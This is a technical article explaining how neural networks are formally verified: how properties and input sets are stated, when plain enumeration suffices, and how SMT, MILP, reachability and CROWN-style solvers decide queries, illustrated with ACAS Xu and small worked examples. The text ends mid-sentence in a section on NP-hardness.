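# Which AI deployments are small enough for exhaustive formal verification

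## What has to be proved, and over which inputs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing is weaker because it checks only the inputs tried, so even a million passed tests don't show that the network will meet the requirement on another input. Engineers once tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged that such evidence would not suffice for a version built on neural networks, because faults can lie between the simulated cases.

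Before *Reluplex*, specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In that paper, Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300. Since 2020, developers of such tools have compared them every year in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, 3,618 problems and one network with 138 million parameters. For a given deployment, however, the size of the network matters less than exactly what was proved and for which inputs, so these figures don't show that almost any network can now be verified.

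### Functions, properties and queries

Once training has ended, a network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

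N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The network seems to return approximately the larger of its two inputs. For (3, 2) the output is 3.049, for (4, 9) it is 9.026, and for (4, 93) it is 92.79. Suppose an engineer needs the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 1 and 10. In that square, the first two neurons always receive positive values, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Only the third neuron switches, at x₁ = x₂, so there are two cases to check. Where x₁ is larger, the error is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂; where x₂ is larger, it is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. Both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.063 on the whole square, so the requirement holds at all of its infinitely many points. If the input range starts at 0 instead of 1, the requirement fails, because the output at (10, 0) is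 10.853. Neither result can be inferred from the three sample outputs.

A property has two parts, an input set and an output condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P defines the relevant inputs and Q defines the acceptable outputs. One network together with one P and one Q makes a query. In practice, a verifier works on the negation by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but violates Q. The property is false if the verifier finds one and holds if it proves that none exists, a result the tools report as "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable.

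A real property looks much the same. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the prototype that Katz and colleagues studied consists of small networks that turn five measurements into scores for five advisories, the lowest score marking the best one. Their third property requires that, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading (both in radians, relative to the own aircraft's heading), v and w the speeds of the own aircraft and the intruder in feet per second, c the score of "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ the scores of the four turns. In symbols:

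for all (ρ, θ, ψ, v, w): if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then c > min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tried. However, the formula they used covers fewer cases than the property stated in words. Headings run from −π to π, and an aircraft flying straight at the observer has a heading of π, which is the same direction as −π. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings slightly to one side of that direction but excludes their mirror images just above −π, which the wording covers. The proof applies only to the formula, so anyone relying on it has to read the formula too.

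### Two meanings of "exhaustive"

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that incomplete verifiers are typically still sound, so a "proved" result from them can be trusted even though they may fail to answer in other cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the 2026 competition, is incomplete because it computes rough limits on the output and returns "unknown" when these are too loose to decide the property. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it found stay within limits. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, since the search may have missed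 a worse input.

A verifier may not have enough time to answer every query. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark whose proposer first ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Of these, 2,994 ended without an answer.

A sound and complete verifier is exhaustive in the sense that it settles its query for every input in a set the engineer chose. An assurance case for a deployment also needs the input sets of all the queries together to contain every input the system can meet in its stated operating conditions. A property that covers all of these inputs is a whole-domain property. The ACAS Xu property above is far from whole-domain, because its box of distances, angles and speeds takes up about one forty-millionth of the full ranges. The seventh property on the same list does cover the whole domain, for one particular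 network and one requirement. It requires that the network never recommend a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, for any distance from 0 to 60,760 feet, any value of the two angles, and any speeds within their full ranges.

Much published work proves a narrower property, local robustness, which means that the output class stays the same for all small changes to one given input. König's comparison of verifiers is typical. It covers 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each, and the verifiers must determine whether any change of at most 0.012 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, alters an image's class. Even if a complete verifier settles every query, the results cover almost none of the inputs the classifier may receive. For the 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits among the tests, one query covers at most a fraction 0.024⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁻¹²⁷⁰, of all possible pixel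 arrays. Volume exaggerates the gap, because nearly all pixel arrays are noise that no camera will ever produce. But the next handwritten 7 the system receives will differ from the stored one by far more than 0.012 in many pixels, so it also lies outside the proof.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) criticises this habit, which it calls "data as specification", in which the known examples end up defining what the network has to get right. It proposes instead to take all inputs that switch a chosen group of neurons on and off in a particular pattern, and to prove that none of them receives the wrong class. This set can extend well beyond the neighbourhood of one image. But the patterns come from training data, so how many future images will show them is an empirical question.

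α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the competition's main track. This rate measures how many queries it could decide within the time limit, not how much of the input space they covered. According to the proposal for one benchmark, cersyve, most of the others consider only small disturbances around data samples or a part of the possible states. Cersyve's queries cover every state in a bounded space, for control tasks with two to six state variables.

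### When plain enumeration is enough

A digital sensor delivers one of finitely many values, so in principle running the network on every possible input and checking each output always covers the whole domain. Whether this crude method is practical depends on the number of bits in the input. The times below assume a billion network evaluations per second.

| Inputs | Number of distinct inputs | Time to try them all |
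|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit sensors | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Three 16-bit sensors (48 bits) | 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 days |
| Five 16-bit sensors | 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| Grey image, 28 by 28 pixels of 8 bits | 2⁶²⁷² ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | more than 10¹⁸⁷¹ years |

Each additional input bit doubles the time needed to check every input, so a thousand times more hardware allows only about ten more bits. Beyond roughly 50 or 60 bits, adding hardware will not make exhaustive checking practical.

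Below that limit, enumeration is hard to beat. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied it to networks of the ACAS Xu type by placing a rounding step in front of the network. The step maps every measurement to the nearest of 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 values for each of the two speeds, giving 860,672 combinations. One processor core ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds. That is about a million evaluations per second, so the billion assumed in the table would take about a thousand such cores. Any number of properties can then be checked by simple comparison of the outputs, whereas the symbolic verifier ReluVal needed 171 seconds for a single property of the same network. Enumeration also works for any architecture, since it only has to run the network. If it uses the hardware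 and software of the final product, rounding errors in the arithmetic cannot invalidate the result.

This method requires changing the product so that the aircraft carries the same rounding step, and all situations that round to the same combination get the same advisory. For ACAS Xu this looks tolerable, because the networks were a compressed form of a lookup table with exactly these grid points, and earlier simulations had shown that using the nearest table entry avoids collisions effectively. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) points out that control systems often have few enough inputs for this method. A controller that needs its five inputs at 16-bit resolution has too many input combinations to check one by one. For such a system, and for any system that takes an image as input, a proof has to treat whole regions of inputs at once, as the two-case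 calculation above did for a square and as symbolic verifiers are designed to do.

### Effective input dimension

A query's effective input dimension is the number of independent quantities that vary within its input set. It is a better measure of difficulty than the network's total number of inputs, which can badly overstate the difficulty. Queries on the same network can have different effective input dimensions. The image classifier VGG16, the 138-million-parameter network in the competition, takes 150,528 numbers as input. Some of its queries let all of them vary, while others let only a single pixel vary and are far smaller problems.

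A benchmark with generated images has the competition's most striking gap between raw and effective size. A generator network draws a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for variations in the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The proposers joined the two into one network and asked whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. The picture has 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels and the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters, but only five quantities vary, because the pixels are intermediate results, like the values inside any other layer. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

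A careless encoding instead increases the input dimension. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, the real disturbance is one number, a slight shift or turn of the camera. But the specification sets separate lower and upper limits for each of 5,376 pixel values, so the effective input dimension is 5,376 instead of 1. The input set then includes images that no camera movement produces, because neighbouring pixels can change independently of each other. A proof over this larger set is still valid for the real disturbance, but it is harder to get, and a counterexample may be an image that could never occur.

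Inputs with few possible values also need care. ACAS Xu has seven inputs, but its designers allowed only five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, which left each network with two fewer inputs but increased the number of queries. If a switch remains an input to the network, for example with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the verifier usually receives the whole interval from 0 to 1, because checking a list of alternatives takes far more computation. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that such an interval contains meaningless values like 0.97. A counterexample found at one of these values may be spurious.

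A query with few input dimensions can still be hard to verify. The seventh ACAS Xu property has five, and Reluplex timed out on it.

### What a formula can express

Everything so far assumed that someone can write down P and Q. For physical quantities this mostly takes diligence, because distances, speeds, voltages and temperatures reach the network as numbers, and their limits are numbers too. The common language for queries is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines what it allows: comparisons between sums, differences and products of input and output values, joined by "and" and "or". The new version also allows statements about hidden neurons and about several networks at once. Engineers can work around some of the language's limits. The proposers of a power grid benchmark needed sines and cosines to express whether a predicted operating point obeys the physical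 constraints, so they added the calculation to the network as extra layers and put simple bounds on its result.

No such trick is available for the word "pedestrian". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. A pedestrian could be defined as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that "leg" and "torso" would then need definitions in terms of pixels, which nobody has either. Bollig adds that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need the network.

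Both halves of the property are missing. Q is missing because the pixel values contain no formal statement of whether a pedestrian is present. *CAMUS* (2019) explains why P is missing too: every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and no one can describe which. Cordeiro and colleagues note that realistic inputs in general have no precise mathematical definition in most cases, so specifications use small regions around the training examples instead. Local robustness therefore dominates the literature on images, because one can state it without knowing what the picture shows.

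Language has the same difficulty. "The chatbot gives no harmful medical advice" is not a condition on numbers, so the competition's safeNLP benchmark substitutes one that is. It starts with generated rewordings of sentences, including medical queries to a chatbot, and uses a separate language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space. The smallest possible box is drawn around the points that belong to one sentence, and a verifier then proves that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the intended class. The proof is sound, but it covers only the classifier. Whether the next patient's phrasing lands inside the box depends on the language model and on how patients phrase their queries.

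One approach is to describe scenes by parameters. CAMUS does this with a driving simulator, where a pedestrian's position is a numerical setting that can be used in a formula. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator for the same purpose, and if the proof fails, the generator can produce the exact image that the perception network gets wrong. The paper acknowledges that the generator makes the analysis partly empirical. Both methods replace the gap in the specification with the question of how faithfully the simulator or generator matches the street, which has to be addressed by measurement rather than proof.

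### From single answers to behaviour over time

The properties above concern one answer of one network, but an operator usually cares about what follows from many answers in a row, such as whether the aircraft stay apart if every ACAS Xu advisory satisfies its property. This is a closed-loop question, meaning that it concerns the network together with the physical system it controls, each acting on the other at every time step. Answering it requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft move and how quickly they respond, and a horizon, which is the length of time or number of control steps for which the claim should hold. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* describes the closed-loop safety of this system under all designed operating conditions as a sort of grand challenge, and concludes that the prototype is unsafe.

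Three families of solvers deal with these questions. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers treat the network as a set of arithmetic constraints and search for a counterexample by case analysis, assuming that a given ReLU neuron is active or inactive and working out the consequences. Optimisation methods compute the worst possible output over the input set. They use either mixed-integer linear programming, in which yes-or-no variables represent the states of the neurons, or branch and bound, which splits the query into smaller ones until a quickly computed bound settles each one. Reachability methods pass the whole input set through the network, and through the model of the physical system if there is one, and check whether the resulting set contains anything forbidden.

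Before choosing among them, someone who wants to know whether a deployment is within reach has to collect some facts about it:

- the inputs that can vary, the range of each in the stated operating conditions, and the resolution at which the sensors deliver them. These give the effective input dimension and show whether enumeration will do;
- the property as a formula. If the engineers can state only local robustness, a proof will cover neighbourhoods of examples and nothing more;
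- the network: number of layers and neurons, activation functions, and any processing before or after it that affects the outcome;
- the horizon, if the claim is about behaviour over time. A claim about single answers has none;
- the model of the surroundings, which means the equations of motion for a closed loop and the simulator or generator for a camera, along with the evidence that it matches reality.

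## How the solvers decide a query

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show what each family of solvers does and where it gets stuck:

y = A − B, with A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let the property be y ≤ 0.6. We can check this by hand. Below x = 0, both neurons return 0. From 0 to 0.5, the output equals x. Beyond 0.5, B grows as fast as A, so the output stays at 0.5 and the property holds. The output is a straight line over each of these three ranges. A real network has far too many such pieces to list, so a solver has to reach the answer another way.

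Both neurons here are unstable, which means that the number arriving at the ReLU can be negative or positive within the input set. All the difficulty in a ReLU network comes from unstable neurons, because a stable neuron either always returns 0 or always passes its input on unchanged. If x could only vary between 0.6 and 1, A and B would both be stable, and ordinary algebra would give y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

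### Bounds and splits

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network, neuron by neuron. A lies between 0 and 1 and B between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, because it combines the largest value of A, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest value of B, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5.

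A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Let z be the number arriving at an unstable neuron, l its lower limit and u its upper limit. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line of the ReLU by the smallest triangle that contains it:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

All three conditions are linear, so a linear programming (LP) solver can find the largest y they allow. For A, the limits are −1 and 1, so the upper edge is 0.5x + 0.5. B enters with a minus sign, so only its two lower edges matter. The largest y is 0.75, at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows A = 0.75 although the real neuron outputs 0.5. This is still above 0.6, so an incomplete verifier would stop here and return "unknown".

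A complete verifier would split the query into two cases. If A is inactive, its output is 0 and y cannot exceed 0. If A is active, then A = x exactly, and B ≥ x − 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5. Both cases keep y below 0.6, which completes the proof. The verifier doesn't need to split B, because the triangle relaxation bounds it tightly enough to cover both of its states at once. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and every complete solver depends on settling most of them in groups, as the bound on B does here.

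### SMT: Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its limits, the algorithm corrects it and shifts other variables so that all equations still hold. Katz and colleagues gave each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allowed the pair to temporarily disagree with the ReLU function.

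In the example, the solver searches for a counterexample with y ≥ 0.6. Suppose it starts with x and both outputs at 0. Since y is too small, it raises A's output to 0.6. A's input is still 0, so the next repair raises x to 0.6. B now receives 0.1 and must output 0.1, which lowers y to 0.5, so the solver raises A's output again. Each round raises x by 0.1 until it reaches its limit of 1. Reluplex splits a neuron only after five such repairs, so it splits only the neurons that need repeated repair.

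Reluplex may not need to split, because it also derives tighter limits as it goes. B is never negative, so y ≥ 0.6 requires A ≥ 0.6. A positive output means that A is active, so x ≥ 0.6. Then B receives at least 0.1, so it is active too, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This contradicts y ≥ 0.6, so the proof needs no split. It works because the search starts from the negated property, so the solver can use a limit on the output to derive limits on the neurons.

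On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the neurons before the derived limits settled the rest. Their proof of the third property took 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, compared with the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that 300 neurons allow. On eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Among the general-purpose solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two SMT solvers solved two each, and two other SMT solvers solved none.

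Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the original repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far each neuron is from satisfying the ReLU function and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point it has found a counterexample. In the example, the total cannot fall below 0.1, because y must reach 0.6 and the real network reaches only 0.5. Marabou then splits the neuron with the largest effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds for the whole network at every step of the search, which Reluplex did not do.

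*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes NeuralSAT, which adds clause learning, the technique behind modern solvers for logical formulas. NeuralSAT gives each neuron a variable that is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. Suppose it first tries A inactive. The resulting bound, y ≤ 0, contradicts y ≥ 0.6, so the solver records the clause "A is active" and applies it from then on. With A active, the bound is y ≤ 0.5, which also contradicts y ≥ 0.6. No choices remain to undo, so the property holds.

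In a larger network, a clause might record that neurons 4 and 9 cannot both be inactive in a counterexample. If the search then makes neuron 4 inactive in another branch, neuron 9 must be active, and the solver can skip the half of that branch where it is inactive. Learned clauses also make restarts worthwhile. NeuralSAT restarts after, for instance, 300 search steps, changing the order of splits but keeping the clauses. On one hard benchmark, this combination increased the number of solved queries by 53%. Shorter clauses rule out more, and *PICID* (2025) extracts them by tracing which splits a finished proof actually used.

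### Mixed-integer programming

The same query can be an optimisation problem: find the largest possible y. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), one yes-or-no variable per unstable neuron is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. Let a be the neuron's output and d its switch, 1 for active and 0 for inactive:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d), d ∈ {0, 1}

When d = 0, the third constraint forces a to be 0, and when d = 1, the fourth forces a to equal z. In each case, the other upper limit has no effect because u or −l is large enough to keep it from restricting a. These are called "big-M" constraints because M stands for a big constant. Stable neurons do not need the switch variable d.

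A MILP solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the constraints back into the triangle relaxation (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*). In the example, this gives a maximum of 0.75, with d = 0.75 for neuron A. The solver then tries d = 0 and d = 1 for A and finds the true maximum of 0.5. The engineer can therefore also use a MILP run to see how much margin the property has.

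The amount of searching depends heavily on l and u. Suppose the first step had given A the limits −10 and 10, which are valid but loose. The upper edge of the triangle becomes 0.5x + 5, and the first bound is 5.25 instead of 0.75. One split still settles the query for this tiny network, but with hundreds of neurons the looseness accumulates and very few branches end early. Looser limits also make more neurons look unstable, and each of those needs another switch.

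Tjeng and colleagues measured this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with queries that let each pixel change by at most 0.1. Their tool took 3.5 seconds per image on average and did not have to branch for at least half of the images. When they computed the limits for arbitrary images and applied the 0.1 restriction only afterwards, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of search steps rose from 2 to 650. Replacing each pair l and u with a symmetric pair −M and M raised the average time to 77 minutes, most of which was spent computing the limits.

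The training method also affects how long a query takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 neurons each, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per query and took 3.5 seconds, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

### Reachable sets: zonotopes and star sets

Reachability methods need a shape for their sets that a computer can store compactly and push through a layer. A zonotope is a centre plus a number of directions, each with a coefficient that varies freely between −1 and 1:

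{ c + e₁g₁ + … + eₘgₘ : −1 ≤ eᵢ ≤ 1 }

Multiplying by weights and adding constants turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU the result is no longer a zonotope, so the method encloses the bent line in a slanted band and adds one direction for the width of the band. For the example, with x = e₁, the usual bands are:

A = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and B = 0.0625 + 0.25e₁ + 0.1875e₃

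Subtracting gives y = 0.1875 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.1875e₃, which is at most 0.875. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 1 because e₁ appears in both neurons and partly cancels. It is looser than the triangle bound of 0.75 because the band has two parallel edges and includes points outside the triangle.

Star sets also have a centre and directions, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain their coefficients, which makes exact propagation possible. At neuron A, the method splits the set at x = 0 into two stars. At B, it splits the right-hand star again at x = 0.5. The three final stars have outputs 0, everything from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5. Together they form the exact reachable set, which contains every output the input set can produce and no others. If the limit had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the stars would also have shown that the violations are exactly the inputs above 0.4.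 But each unstable neuron can double the number of stars.

The alternative is to enclose each unstable neuron's output in its triangle and keep a single star, which gives 0.75 in the example. Exact and enclosing propagation work well in sequence. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the tool NNV first tests samples for a counterexample, then tries a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one, and uses exact stars only if none of these decides the query. CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes and split the query when the enclosure is too loose. Reachability methods are also the usual choice for closed loops.

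### Linear bounds: CROWN and α,β-CROWN

LP solvers get good bounds from triangles but are slow on large networks. CROWN gets similar bounds with little more than matrix multiplication. It keeps the upper edge of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges by one line, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Then it works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by a line until only the inputs remain. For the example:

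y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − α(x − 0.5)

Every α in that range gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and leave 0.75, the same as the LP bound. In a real network, each unstable neuron can have its own α, and the tool improves them all together by following the gradient, as in network training. It can stop at any time and the bounds will still be valid.

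Branch and bound makes CROWN complete. However, the plain method bounds each neuron separately, so splitting on one neuron may not improve the bounds at the others, a weakness that *Closing the Loop* (2026) also notes. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is active. Then x₂ − x₁ cannot be positive, but a bound over the whole input square still allows it to be as high as 2.

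*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this with a second set of adjustable numbers. In the active case, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 to an upper bound can only raise it, which keeps it valid. With β = 1, the expression x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂) becomes 0, which is the correct limit. The tool searches for good values of α and β together, which is why it is called α,β-CROWN.

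These computations suit graphics processors (GPUs). Every open case involves the same matrix products with slightly different limits, so a GPU can bound a large batch of cases at once. LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on GPUs. On a common set of image queries, Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with LP solvers.

### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

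A split can cut the input range or fix the state of a neuron. The two usually differ, but in the example cutting at x = 0 has the same effect as fixing A, because A receives x itself. Cutting an input range tightens the limits of all neurons at once and works for any activation function, but every additional input multiplies the work. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, and halving each of 784 pixels once gives about 10²³⁶. The number of neuron splits depends on how many neurons are unstable, regardless of the number of inputs.

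When splitting on inputs, the quality of the bound decides how many boxes the proof needs. If the tool halves every interval that it cannot yet settle, the example works out as follows:

| Type of bound | Bound on y without a split | Intervals needed to prove y ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 10 |
| Zonotope | 0.875 | 3 |
| Triangle with LP, or CROWN with the best slopes | 0.75 | 2 |

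Interval arithmetic has to split the range from 0.5 to 1 into eight pieces, because on each piece its bound exceeds 0.5 by the piece's full width. With several inputs, the gap between good and bad bounds grows quickly.

The order in which a tool splits on neurons matters. To save time, many tools compute the limits of the hidden neurons once at the start and keep them. If such a tool splits on B first, A retains its old limits of −1 and 1, and the bound stays at 0.75 in both halves. Tools therefore estimate beforehand which neuron would improve the bound most. Tools also waste time by computing a bound after every split on the way to a case they can settle. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reduced average running times by 17 to 30% by searching directly for the point where there are enough splits to settle the case.

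### Cutting planes and clipping

Plain branch and bound does not reuse results from a finished branch. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) turns each finished branch into a cutting plane, an extra linear inequality that every counterexample must satisfy. If the solver proves the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are inactive, at least one of them must be active in any counterexample, so d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1. This inequality is a learned clause in arithmetic form, and it can improve bounds in branches that have not yet split on either neuron. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cutting planes from a MILP solver, which on large networks may not return any before time runs out.

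Clipping removes the parts of the input set where an existing bound already proves the property. In the example, CROWN with α = 0 gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. This bound is poor over the whole range, where it reaches 1, but it is below 0.6 wherever x is below 0.2, so only the range from 0.2 to 1 still needs checking. On that range, A is stable and CROWN with α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof without a split. Clipping also fixes the bad split on B. The case "B inactive" means x ≤ 0.5, so the tool can shrink the input range to match and lower A's upper limit from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the bound on that half to 0.5.

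Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) built this into α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify*. This cut the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million on the ACAS Xu queries and from 142 million to 5.3 million on a benchmark about stable controllers. On a third benchmark, the more thorough of their two versions halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each case took longer. The simpler version, which only shrinks the input box, took 1,166 seconds.

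### Choosing a solver, and how each one fails

The families now overlap. Marabou can hand the query to a MILP solver, and α,β-CROWN uses MILP for smaller networks. Vibecheck, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, MILP and CROWN-style bounds with its own GPU search. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it came second in the competition. Still, a tool has to rely mainly on one kind of split and one kind of bound, and the best choice depends on the query.

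Splitting on inputs is the natural way to start when a network has few of them, whether the bounds come from CROWN, zonotopes or stars. Marabou does this by default for up to ten inputs when it divides a query among several processors. On the ACAS Xu queries, which have five inputs, the star-set tool nnenum proved 139 properties in 213 seconds total in 2021, and α,β-CROWN with clipping later proved the same number in about 150 seconds on different hardware. Marabou proved 134 in 1,342 seconds.

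MILP and SMT solvers suit small networks with many inputs, as long as the unstable neurons number in the tens or low hundreds. MILP is especially useful when the engineer needs the exact worst case, and SMT when the property combines many conditions with "and" and "or". Both work best when every layer is piecewise linear, as with ReLU. Marabou handles smooth activation functions through approximations that it refines step by step, but it supports only two common ones. Tools based on linear bounds support many more.

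Linear bounds and neuron splits, run on a GPU, work best for large networks with small input sets. A small input set keeps most neurons stable, so even a network with millions of parameters may leave a manageable number of cases. On 200 queries about an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters, of which at most 157 can be true, Marabou proved none and PyRAT proved 49. The 2021 version of α,β-CROWN proved 135, and adding cutting planes and clipping raised that to 144. When a large network also has an input set that is large in many dimensions, there are too many input dimensions and unstable neurons to split, and none of the solver families works well.

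The most common failure of a complete solver is a timeout. When Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. With clipping, it needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. Timeouts are usually hard to predict, since the number of open cases may grow for hours before it shrinks. But a branch-and-bound run that stops early still gives a valid bound from the cases explored so far. If the property requires a limit of 0.6 and the run proves 0.63, an engineer may be able to accept the weaker limit.

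A solver can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Exact star-set methods run this risk because they must keep each star in memory until they process it, and GPU tools have to work on fewer cases at once when the network is large. Recording the proof for an independent check uses more memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that these records can need a lot of memory even for small networks, because their size grows with the number of splits.

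When an incomplete method fails, it returns "unknown", usually within seconds. This result does not show whether the property is true. In the example, the triangle bound of 0.75 left a true property undecided, and the result would also have been "unknown" for a limit of 0.45, which the network violates. The sensible next step is to look for a counterexample by sampling and, if none turns up, to split.

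## Estimating the cost from the number of inputs and neurons

A complete solver may take anywhere from seconds to centuries to settle a query. The number of inputs that vary and the number of unstable neurons each give an upper bound on the work, and each bound grows exponentially with that number. Solvers usually do far less work than these bounds allow, so an estimate also needs measurements.

### The worst case

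Computer scientists show that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Katz and colleagues did this for the verification of ReLU networks, using 3-SAT as the known hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst formulas.

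The translation turns each variable into an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise, so summing it over all clauses gives the number of true clauses. A verifier that can decide whether the sum ever reaches the total number of clauses can also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

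However, inputs are real numbers, and setting them all to 0.5 makes every clause equal 1, so the network needs an extra part that detects values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues proposed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that this doesn't detect any of those values, because its output stays in the accepted range for every x from 0 to 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

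The original proof had a second gap. A problem is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as 3-SAT and every "yes" answer (here, that a counterexample exists) has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but didn't show that one with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the neurons instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can find a matching input in polynomial time. Their argument also shows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound.

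They then proved that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough to make the problem hard. For n variables and m clauses, their network computes

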